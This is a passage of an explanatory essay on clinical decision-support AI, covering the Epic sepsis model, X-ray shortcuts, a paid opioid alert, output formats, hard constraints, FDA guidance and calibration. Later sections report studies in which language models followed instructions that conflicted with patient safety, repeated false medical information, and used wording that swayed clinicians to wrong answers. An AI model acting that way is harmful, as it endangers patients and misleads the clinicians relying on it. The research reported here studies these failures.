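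The evidence on antibiotics is better because it includes a randomised trial. At MetroHealth in Cleveland in 2019, researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to two groups, and staff saw the model's alerts for only one of them. The final analysis covered 598 patients. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reported that the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over 28 days, the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported no statistically significant differences in length of stay or hospital deaths.

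The trial and the Michigan analysis may both be right. An alert that comes after a doctor has begun to worry can still get a busy department to act, or bring in someone else. The pharmacists at MetroHealth, who also saw the alerts, liked the system most. So a leaky model may be a decent reminder, but a hospital that bought it to find patients nobody had noticed would be disappointed. The reminder also does not work everywhere. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the same model, by Burgin and others, that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

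Whether to remove an input depends on who will receive the prediction. A doctor's order is useless as an input to an alert for that doctor, who already knows about it, but it could be useful in a list that tells a pharmacist which patients need a drug soon. For each input, developers can write down who creates it, when it enters the record and whether the recipient already knows it.

### What the second version changed

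Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, which hospitals can retrain on their own records, and its label follows Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic's spokesperson said this definition did not exist when the company developed its first model.

The new model passed the test that the old one failed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, which had all retrained the model locally. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians showed any sign of recognising sepsis. When the model flagged a true case, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians,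 depending on the health system.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from restricting the inputs, because Epic changed the algorithm, the training data and the label at the same time, and Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among the new model's inputs. In their study of 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The lactate result is hard to interpret because a second measure, which reflects how many flagged patients truly have sepsis, rose in the same comparison, but it is still a reason to test each kind of order separately.

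False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged in Wong's four health systems had sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model without local retraining. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

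The label still depends on clinicians' decisions. Sepsis-3, as calculated from hospital records, counts an infection only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore missed any patient with sepsis whom nobody treated. Such patients appear healthy in the data, like the untested members of group B, and restricting the inputs cannot change that. To find these patients, a hospital would have to ask clinicians to review the charts of a sample of untreated patients.

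In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, while 95 were using the new version.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Images can also leak the answer. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain air from the chest, and X-rays taken afterwards show the tube. A network trained to find collapsed lungs can therefore do well by detecting the tube instead.

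Suppose a test set contains 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and 80 of them show a drain that doctors had already inserted. A network that only detects drains will find 80% of the collapsed lungs but miss the 20 untreated cases, which are the ones a doctor needs to hear about.

Other shortcuts come from how hospitals take images. Staff bring a portable X-ray machine to patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so any visible trace of the machine in the image helps predict serious illness.

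The most direct test is to measure accuracy separately for images with and without the suspected shortcut. A radiologist may have to mark chest drains by hand, because the label records only whether the lung had collapsed. Developers can also edit the images. If erasing a drain lowers the score, or adding one to a healthy chest raises it, the network is using the drain. They can also black out the lungs and train a network on the rest of the image. If it can still predict the diagnosis, the background contains a shortcut.

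Two popular checks are weaker at detecting whether a network relies on chest drains. A heat map shows which parts of an image most affected the score, but it may highlight the lung whether the network is using the lung or the drain lying across it. Testing at another hospital exposes shortcuts specific to the first one, such as its style of labelling X-rays, but the network can still rely on drains because doctors at the second hospital use them too.

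When developers find that a model relies on a shortcut, the cleanest fix is to train it only on X-rays taken before treatment, if there are enough of them. Cropping can remove a label in the corner of the image, but not a tube in the middle of the chest.

### Removing sensitive variables

Developers sometimes remove an input because they fear that using it is unfair, not because it leaks the label. Race and sex are the usual candidates. Let A be the patient's group and X the remaining inputs. A model trained without A moves towards

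E[Y|X] = Σₐ P(A=a|X) × E[Y|X, A=a]

This is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by the probability that a patient with inputs X belongs to that group. The formula shows why removal can fail and why it can do harm.

If the other inputs reveal the group, one of the weights is close to 1 and the prediction hardly changes. A record that mentions a pregnancy or a prostate test reveals the patient's sex. Postcodes, languages and past patterns of care can indicate race to varying degrees. A model may also reproduce a disparity without identifying anyone's group. The cost algorithm did this through past spending, although its developers had left out race.

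If the other inputs do not reveal a patient's group, the model predicts the average risk for everyone, which mostly reflects the larger group. Suppose a certain test result means a 10% risk of disease for men and 20% for women, and 80% of the patients with this result are men. Without sex as an input, an accurate model predicts 12% for everyone. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 15%, removing sex denies needed treatment to the women it was meant to protect.

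Removing the group variable is more attractive when the difference between groups comes from the records rather than the patients. In the first section's example, the labels showed 18 cases per 100 people in group A and 12 in group B, although the true figures were 20 and 30. If the groups are the same size and nothing else distinguishes them, a model without the group variable predicts a 15% risk for both. This is better than ranking the sicker group lower, but 15% is still half of group B's true risk.

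Sometimes a model needs the group variable to compensate for a poor record. Suppose the parents of patients in one group rarely saw a doctor. "No family history of cancer" is then weaker evidence of low risk for those patients, because their relatives may have had cancers that nobody diagnosed. A model can give the entry less weight for them only if it has the group variable.

Developers need to find out why the groups differ before they decide whether to use a variable such as race or sex as an input, and the data alone will rarely explain the difference. Clinicians may know whether there is a biological reason, and members of the affected group may know why people avoid the clinic. If the team leaves the variable out of the model's inputs, it should still keep the data for testing. A hospital that deletes race or sex from its records can no longer check whether its model works equally well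 for each group.

### Restricting a language model to approved documents

A language model has no fixed list of inputs to prune. It can repeat a wrong dose that it picked up somewhere in its training text, and nobody can easily tell where. One remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Curation limits the search to documents that somebody has approved. A typical system works in four steps:

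1. Editors choose guidelines, drug references and journals, and software cuts them into short passages.
2. A separate model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
3. When a doctor asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose vectors are closest.
4. The language model receives the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.

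When a model is instructed to answer only from supplied passages and cite them, the doctor can check the citations, and the editors can replace a guideline without retraining the model. But if the passages don't contain the answer, the model may still fall back on what it learned in training. Developers can add a check that compares each sentence with the passage it cites, though that check usually relies on another language model.

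The search also measures similarity of subject, not whether a passage is right. An old guideline and its replacement cover the same topics in much the same words, so their vectors will be close together. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a guideline on prescribing opioids in 2016 and replaced it in 2022. A collection with both needs a rule that hides the old one, and somebody has to notice when a new version comes out.

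Approved sources can disagree even when all of them are current. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same hospital encounters. They counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the CDC's surveillance definition, and 2,366 under a definition based on the federal measure of hospital quality. All three come from reputable bodies and serve different purposes. A doctor who asks whether a patient has sepsis could get a different answer depending on which passage the software retrieved, so the editors should record what each definition is for.

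Curation cannot supply evidence that nobody published. If 40 teams test a useless drug, one may get a favourable result by chance. If only that team publishes, a search of the best journals will find one good trial in the drug's favour, and the language model will summarise it faithfully. Adding trial registries would help, because they list studies that started but never reported results. They can't help where nobody has run the right trial, as with heart-rhythm drugs before CAST.

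A fair test of retrieval compares the same language model with and without it, because irrelevant passages can make a good answer worse. The test should also check separately whether the search found the right passage, whether the answer follows that passage, and whether the advice suits the patient. A system can do very well on the first two checks and still give bad advice if the guidance in the passage is bad.

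### The opioid alert

Sometimes the person choosing a system's content does not want it to give the best advice. Practice Fusion, an American company, sold electronic record software to doctors' offices. From July 2016 to the spring of 2019, the software included an alert that the opioid manufacturer Purdue Pharma had paid about $1 million for. Doctors did not know Purdue had paid for it. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) uses court documents to describe how the alert worked and estimates its effect on prescribing.

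Purdue wanted to sell more of its extended-release opioids. An alert that recommended them to everybody would have looked suspicious, so Practice Fusion made the alert look like ordinary pain care. The software first asked the doctor to record a pain score, then offered a pain questionnaire. A menu of treatments appeared if the patient reported a score of 4 or more out of 10 twice within four months, or if the questionnaire led to a diagnosis of chronic pain. The menu always included "Opioid Therapy", even for pain that was not severe or that other drugs could treat, contrary to the warnings on the opioids' labels.

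The other options on the menu came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about opioid abuse, which was not written as a guide to treating chronic pain. A rule that restricted the software to leading journals would have allowed the article.

The alert appeared more than 230 million times. To measure its effect, Li and Zhou compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other systems, about 57,000 doctors in all. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other to cancel out anything that affects both equally. The table gives the average number of prescription claims for long-acting opioids per doctor per year under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

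| | 2013–2015 (before) | 2016–2018 (alert active) | 2019–2021 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups because regulators were tightening opioid rules throughout the period, but it fell less among Practice Fusion's users. While the alert was active, their average dropped by 2.5 claims and the other doctors' by 3.6, a difference of 1.1 claims a year. By the last period, the difference had grown to 2.1. After adjusting for the doctors' patients and locations, Li and Zhou estimate that the alert raised long-acting opioid claims by 5.9% while it was active, and that after Practice Fusion removed it, claims were 11.6% higher than they would have been without the alert.

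The doctors were not randomly assigned to their software, and Practice Fusion's users prescribed less to begin with. If the new rules mainly affected heavy prescribers, the other doctors' prescribing would have fallen further even without the alert. But the two groups had followed similar trends before the alert, and there was no significant difference in short-acting opioids, which Purdue had not paid to promote. Doctors had also chosen their software before the alert existed. The estimate for the years when the alert was active is therefore fairly convincing.

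The increase after removal is more surprising. Part of the reason may be that the effect built up gradually, so the average for 2016–2018 includes early months when it was small or absent. The alert also ran for the first few months of 2019. The doctors seem to have acquired a habit, rather than responding to continued requests from patients who had become addicted. Li and Zhou found that the affected doctors were prescribing to more patients, not giving more to each one. The effect was also about as large among doctors who had moved or changed employers and so were seeing new patients.

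State limits on opioid prescribing did not noticeably reduce the lasting effect. The effect was smaller in states where the public paid more attention to Practice Fusion's 2020 legal settlement, which suggests that doctors change their habits when they learn they were manipulated. A vendor that withdraws bad content should therefore tell everyone who saw it what was wrong and who paid for it, since deleting it quietly leaves the habit in place.

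### Separating money from content

Purdue's payment could have influenced whether the software included questions about pain, what score triggered the menu, which treatments the menu listed, and which patients the alert covered. Practice Fusion could have favored Purdue in each of these choices without writing anything false, so checking the text for errors would not have been enough.

A company that profits from a recommendation should therefore have no say in any of these choices, including the choice of subject. An accurate, balanced reminder about a disease can still be an advertisement if the sponsor makes the main drug for it. The vendor's income also should not depend on how often the software suggests a product or how many prescriptions follow. Disclosing the sponsor is worthwhile, but it doesn't let a doctor tell whether the sponsor's money changed the threshold.

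Banning all information from drug companies would go too far, because manufacturers run many of the trials and often know the most about their products' side effects. They can submit evidence openly, like anyone else, and leave the decision to people they do not pay.

Those people should include clinicians who treat the condition, a pharmacist, someone trained to judge medical evidence, and patients. None should have a financial tie to a product under review. The vendor can run such a panel for the content it ships to all its customers, but each hospital also needs the power to refuse or change that content. Hospitals already make some of these decisions. At Michigan, an operations committee chose the score at which the sepsis model would trigger an alert.

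Hospitals have their own interests, such as keeping the drug budget down, so the panel should not consist only of managers. For each source or rule, the panel should record who proposed it, who paid for the work, which version is in use and when the approval expires. Engineers should not be able to change a threshold or add a menu option without a new approval, and one named person should be able to switch off a dangerous alert the same day.

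## Restricting what a system may recommend or do

Designers can also restrict what a system may recommend or do, because the form of an output affects how much harm a wrong objective can do. In Practice Fusion's opioid alert, for example, doctors chose "Opioid Therapy" from a menu, and the alert itself never prescribed anything.

### From a finding to an order

The 1990s pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The table shows what that error could do in six forms of output, ordered roughly by how far each commits the doctor.

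| Output | For a patient with pneumonia and asthma | What the error does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "Asthma on record, oxygen saturation 91%" | Very little, unless the model also chooses which findings to show |
| Risk score | "Risk of death: 3%" | The doctor may underestimate the danger, but can weigh the score against other knowledge |
| List of options | Home treatment, then a general ward | The doctor may not think of intensive care, which is missing |
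| List of options to avoid | "Avoid intensive care" | The doctor may reject the right treatment |
| One recommendation | "Treat at home" | The doctor has to overrule the software to give the right treatment |
| Order carried out | The software books the discharge | The patient goes home unless somebody notices in time |

A weaker form of output leaves the rule about asthma uncorrected, but it lets a doctor who knows that asthmatics need more care disregard the rule. It helps little if the doctor lacks that knowledge.

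Restricting what a system may recommend or do limits the benefit as well as the harm. Suppose a system's advice is right for 90 patients in 100 and wrong for 10. Following right advice raises a patient's health by one point, and following wrong advice lowers it by five. If the system carries out its own advice, the net gain is 90 − 50 = 40 points. If it only makes recommendations, and doctors follow 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the net gain is 72 − 20 = 52. If it shows only a risk score, and doctors act on 30% of the right scores and 20% of the wrong ones, the net gain is 27 − 10 = 17.

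The recommendation performs better in this invented example because doctors reject wrong advice much more often than right advice. Whether real doctors do that seems to depend on the form of the advice.

### An experiment on sepsis advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave critical care doctors three forms of advice from a model trained on the records of 21,065 patients with probable sepsis. For each new patient, the model finds the 100 most similar cases and sorts them by which of twelve treatment plans they received. The plans combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove it) with three about vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure (none, one or several). The estimated risk of a plan is the share of similar patients who received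 it and died in hospital.

That death rate is a proxy for the plan's effect on a patient. The sample screen in the paper recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors. Doctors often do this because a patient is recovering, so the plan can have a low death rate without saving anyone. Comparing similar patients reduces the problem, but only to the extent that the record contains the signs of recovery the doctors saw.

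In a retrospective test on 6,928 other patients, the model's recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' actual decisions, but the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the model scored lower than the doctors. That difference could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was significant.

The experiment used six complex cases, because doctors need the most help with those. Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care doctors completed it. Each read four to six written cases and, for each case, chose one of 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. Each doctor was randomly assigned to see a single recommended treatment, two or three "options to consider", or one to three "options to avoid". Each doctor also treated one case without advice. Five specialists had already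 rated every plan without seeing the model's output, and a doctor's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation, the most directive form of advice, did best, even though the advice itself was poor. Their choices were significantly better than those of doctors who saw options to avoid (P = 0.002), but not significantly better than those of doctors who had no advice (P = 0.077). No other form of advice was significantly better or worse than none.

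The lists still influenced doctors' judgement. Seeing "options to consider" raised the share of doctors who chose a listed plan from 15.6% to 38.5%. When the listed plans were poor, 17.8% of doctors who saw the list chose one, compared with 1.8% of unaided doctors. Some doctors also found it frustrating to get opposing suggestions with similar estimated risks.

A list of options to avoid had its clearest effect on doctors' choices when its warnings were wrong. Sound warnings changed almost nothing, because few doctors wanted those plans anyway (5.2% chose one without the list and 5.0% with it). When the list wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of doctors who chose that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The model's proxy may contribute to such mistakes, since the treatments that doctors reserve for the sickest patients will tend to have high death rates.

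The single recommendation also raised the share of doctors choosing the model's plan from 8.0% to 26.8%, with no clear sign that they followed good advice more readily than poor advice. But doctors who saw the recommendation often changed it slightly, for instance by accepting the advice about fluid and adjusting the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a plan next to the recommended one, compared with 25.5% of unaided doctors (P = 0.09). When it was good, 21.3% did so, compared with 48.7% of unaided doctors.

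Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think that one simple suggestion prompts a doctor who disagrees with it to look at the patient again. A few of the doctors' comments support this. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder, and five of those had seen the single recommendation. But with only six cases, the best plan may by chance have been close to the model's poor one, so that a doctor who moved partway towards the model reached it.

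The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis. In their preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, the single recommendation also did better than options to avoid, but only just (P = 0.049). Most participants worked in academic hospitals, nobody treated a real patient, and the specialists' ratings are a proxy for survival. The experiment is good enough evidence against assuming that a less directive output is safer, but it is too small to show that hospitals should prefer single recommendations.

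### Limits on treatments and doses

A hard constraint removes some actions before the system chooses. Let m(x, a) be the estimated death rate for patient x under treatment a, and let A(x) be the set of treatments that the designers permit for that patient. The system then recommends

a* = the treatment a in A(x) with the smallest m(x, a)

The constraint holds even if m is badly wrong, provided that the rule defining A(x) does not depend on m.

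The simplest version is a fixed list, such as the twelve plans in the sepsis model. A pharmacist can check twelve plans in advance, which nobody can do for every possible prescription. But the list may leave out the best plan. Doctors in the experiment could also choose conditional plans, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient does not respond. The model could not suggest these, so software that carried out its own orders could not have used them. In one case, doctors who saw the model's single recommendation chose a conditional plan 24 percentage points more often than unaided doctors did.

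A dose limit caps a quantity such as the infusion rate, the total over a day or the change within an hour. Pharmacists need to vary the limits by patients' weight and kidney function, and software outside the model should enforce them. A limit can stop a tenfold overdose, but it cannot catch the wrong drug or a dose that is too low.

A wrong objective can also lead a system to recommend the maximum dose it is allowed to. If a reward favours lower doses of norepinephrine, a system that also controls vasopressin may recommend as much vasopressin as the designers allow. Developers should therefore count how often the recommended dose is at the limit. A high count is a good reason to check the objective, though it doesn't prove that the objective is wrong, since some patients need the maximum dose.

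Designers can also confine a system to treatments that many similar patients received. Suppose a plan has a true death rate of 30%, and only 3 of the 100 most similar patients received it. There is a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three survived, in which case the system would estimate a death rate of zero and prefer this plan to one with 8 deaths among 40 patients (20%). Comparing twelve plans makes such errors more likely, because the system picks the lowest estimate, and an estimate can be low by chance.

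If A(x) contains only plans that at least 20 similar patients received, the chance that a plan with a 30% death rate shows no deaths is less than one in a thousand (0.7²⁰). It would still look better than the plan with a 20% death rate about 11% of the time, so a minimum count reduces the problem but does not remove it.

This constraint could have blocked the pneumonia error. The records would contain few asthmatics treated at home, so a system that compared treatments could not recommend home care for them. But if the sepsis model's tendency to recommend weaning patients off vasopressors comes from confounding, the constraint would not help, because doctors routinely wean patients off them.

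Restricting a system to treatments that enough patients have already received ties it to past practice. The system cannot recommend a new drug until enough patients have taken it. If doctors rarely offered a treatment to one group of patients, the system will not recommend it to that group either, however well it works.

Designers must also decide what happens after a constraint removes the system's first choice. The system ranked its second choice using the same faulty estimate, so that choice may also be unsound. The software should at least tell the doctor which rule blocked the first choice. It can also pass the case to a clinician without any recommendation.

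### A filter for cruel recommendations

Cohen, Nissanholtz-Gannot and Adler (2026), in *The AI inversion model*, propose a constraint on ethical grounds. They think it is easier to define what a medical system must not do than to define a good decision. Their filter converts the text of a recommendation into a vector and compares it with two reference vectors, which software builds from court rulings, laws and writing on medical ethics. One represents "Absolute Evil", modelled on a psychopath's indifference to suffering. The other represents "Absolute Necessity", meaning justified care. If S_bad and S_good are the similarities to the two, the filter calculates

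P-score = S_bad / (S_good + S_bad)

A recommendation is approved if the P-score is below 0.45, and blocked and referred for human review if the score is above 0.55. The proposal does not specify an outcome for scores in between.

In one of the paper's three invented scenarios, a system proposes to start an operation without checking for consent. The proposal has a similarity of 0.15 to justified care and 0.85 to evil, which gives a P-score of 0.85, so the filter stops the preparations. Cohen and colleagues did not test the filter on any clinical dataset, and they describe both thresholds as placeholders.

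The formula has a weakness that does not appear in the scenarios. A P-score exceeds 0.55 only if S_bad is more than 1.22 times S_good, but a recommendation could easily be similar to both reference vectors, because two texts about the same operation share much of their vocabulary. If a recommendation has a similarity of 0.80 to evil and 0.70 to justified care, its P-score is 0.53 and the filter does not block it.

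More importantly, cruel language is a poor indicator of harmful advice. A recommendation for the wrong drug can be worded considerately. A message that offers a nurse to the patient with the higher cost score contains no psychopathic language, even if another patient is sicker. The filter also treats the speed and direction of shifts in the text's meaning as a sign of "bad faith", but there is no evidence that this detects a wrong objective.

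Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that preventing vice does not create virtue, and that their filter may block too much. Their idea of prohibiting specific actions is still useful, and ordinary rules can implement it more reliably. To prevent surgery without consent, hospital software can refuse to schedule a routine operation unless the record contains a signed consent form. This rule doesn't require measuring evil, and anyone can see why it blocked the operation.

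### Reminders to a language model

A language model writes free text, so designers cannot check every possible output in advance. They can make it choose from a fixed list, as with the sepsis plans, or add an instruction, which the model may not follow.

*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system. The researchers gave 20 open-weight models instructions that conflicted with a patient's safety and had them choose between harmful and safe actions. A short reminder to verify or escalate such instructions cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and helped 19 of the 20 models.

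The study's more than 10 million outputs came from repeated runs of 601 cases. Of those cases, 501 were variants of 50 templates, and the other 100 came from a hospital database. In 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, the model gave the same type of answer every time. In some of the other groups, it switched between safe and harmful choices, so one safe answer in a test is weak evidence that the next will be safe. The cases were multiple-choice, and the study did not estimate how often deployed systems cause harm.

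An earlier Mount Sinai study tested six models on 300 cases and found a similar pattern. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on false medical information in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). Cautionary prompts reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

A reminder such as "check unsafe doses" is worth including, like the instruction to put the patient's care first, but it is a poor substitute for a hard constraint where one is possible. A model given that reminder may still recommend an unsafe dose, whereas a correctly written dose limit blocks the order every time.

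### How wording sways a decision

A language model can also influence doctors through its choice of words. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered sample questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a language model's analysis, and could then change their answers. The researchers collected 939 responses using eight models.

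The analyses raised accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of responses. The rate was 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and 6.6% for the worst small model.

One participant had correctly relied on the fact that a patient with earwax could hear well, but switched to a wrong answer after reading in the model's output that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. Participants whose first answer was correct switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6% of the time when the model's answer was correct. Checking only the model's final answer would therefore miss some of the harm.

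Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to wording, such as language that makes a possible loss stand out. The evidence for that is weaker because they did not show people the same facts in different words. To isolate wording, they fixed the facts and used a language model to simulate two readers, one told to reason from probabilities and the other to show human biases. The readers disagreed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 wrote the text and 14.6% when Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, wrote it. The difference between writers is interesting, but the instruction to be biased caused part of the disagreement.

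Their introductory example shows how hard it is to separate wording from content. They present "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two descriptions of the same data. These are different facts, because a patient can improve and still have adverse effects, or fail to improve without having any.

Designers can remove much of a model's freedom in how it presents options by using a template that always gives the benefits and harms of each option over the same time period and for the same number of patients. They could then show doctors the same facts in the template and in the model's own words, and compare the doctors' decisions. A template won't correct a wrong risk estimate, but it prevents the model from making the estimate more persuasive through its wording.

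### What US regulators allow

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The latest guidance from the FDA, dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
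3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software meets the third criterion if it lists treatments, even in ranked order, but not if it recommends only one. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single treatment if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The evidence that only one option is appropriate should come from outside the model, since a system trained on a bad proxy can rank one treatment far above the rest.

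The guidance recommends that developers satisfy the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, the inputs, and the data behind the algorithm, and by explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected information about the patient. In one of the guidance's examples, software that ranks depression treatments counts as a device because it does not give doctors the full reports of the studies it relies on.

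Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A tool that estimates someone's future cardiovascular risk may therefore fall outside the device rules, but the rules do cover sepsis alarms and tools that predict a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

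Independent review could expose a proxy, but the guidance does not explicitly recommend that developers name the label or explain how it differs from the intended outcome. A doctor could read a full account of the data and accuracy of the back-pain tool that predicted past referrals and still believe that it predicted which treatment works. The four criteria also do not cover who paid for the content, and the guidance does not address labelling rules for software that a drug company distributes or has others distribute.

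Lawyers have raised other objections. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the test for urgency from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time critical". It also criticises the guidance for not addressing AI or tools for patients, although the current text does mention AI, but only in a list of methods that a developer might describe. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency made the main revision on 6 January without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

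The FDA asked for comments on language models and similar systems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026 that is not draft guidance and changes no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper rates software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The levels of independence run from "non-directive information" through "action-directing information" to supervised and then autonomous action. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but asks for refinements.

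Considering harm separately from directiveness is sensible because a list can be less directive than a recommendation and still steer doctors away from a good treatment. The sepsis experiment suggests that regulators should ask developers to measure how each form of advice changes decisions, instead of inferring the effect from the format.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals told the agency that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools. This is largely right for proxy errors, because a doctor can review the reasons a language model gives for a treatment without learning what reward shaped its advice.

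## Calibrating the system's confidence

Limits on what a system may recommend do not change the probabilities it displays. When a sepsis model shows a risk of 20%, doctors need to know whether about 20 in 100 such patients really have sepsis. Developers can check this and often correct the figure without retraining the model. But the usual checks and corrections compare the model's scores with the recorded label, so they can make a score look more trustworthy than it is.

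### Measuring calibration

For a yes-or-no label Y, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

*Before the Clinic* (2025) lists several measures of how far a model falls short of perfect calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean score and the observed frequency across groups of predictions with similar scores, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0).

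Suppose a model gives 100 patients a score of 10% and another 100 a score of 40%. In the first group 15 patients have the label, and in the second group 30 do.

ECE = ½ × |0.15 − 0.10| + ½ × |0.30 − 0.40| = 0.075

Brier score = (15 × 0.9² + 85 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.6² + 70 × 0.4²) / 200 = 0.175

The scores are therefore off by 7.5 percentage points on average. Giving everyone the overall risk of 22.5% would reduce the ECE to zero and yield a Brier score of 0.174, slightly better than the model's. But a score that is the same for everyone can't be used to distinguish between patients, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model is useful.

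A low Brier score can mean little when a condition is rare. On 14 mostly rare chest X-ray findings, *MIRROR* (2026) reports a score of 0.0453 for a trained network. A model that ignored the image and always predicted each finding's overall frequency would have scored 0.0472.

### Correcting the probabilities

To recalibrate a model, developers take patients it did not train on, compare their scores with their labels, and fit a function that converts old scores into new ones. Logistic recalibration uses

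log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the old score and p′ the new one. Raising a raises every probability, and a value of b below 1 makes the scores less extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 10% becomes 25%.

Isotonic regression sorts patients by score and averages neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the score rises. If three equal groups with scores of 10%, 20% and 30% have observed frequencies of 8%, 16% and 12%, it assigns 8% to the first group and 14% to the other two. Because it assumes no formula, it can fit any rising curve, but it needs more patients than the logistic method, which estimates only two numbers.

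Temperature scaling is common for neural networks that choose among several answers. It divides the network's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the answers. With only two answers, a temperature of 2 has the same effect as setting a = 0 and b = 0.5.

For a yes-or-no label, these methods correct the predicted probabilities without changing the order of patients, except that isotonic regression creates ties.

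### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a list of diagnoses that should include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual version has four steps:

1. Train the model on some patients and set aside n others as a calibration set.
2. For each patient in the calibration set, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded diagnosis.
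3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest, and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 patients it is the 90th.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If a patient's probabilities are 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot in the lung, the list includes only pneumonia and heart failure.

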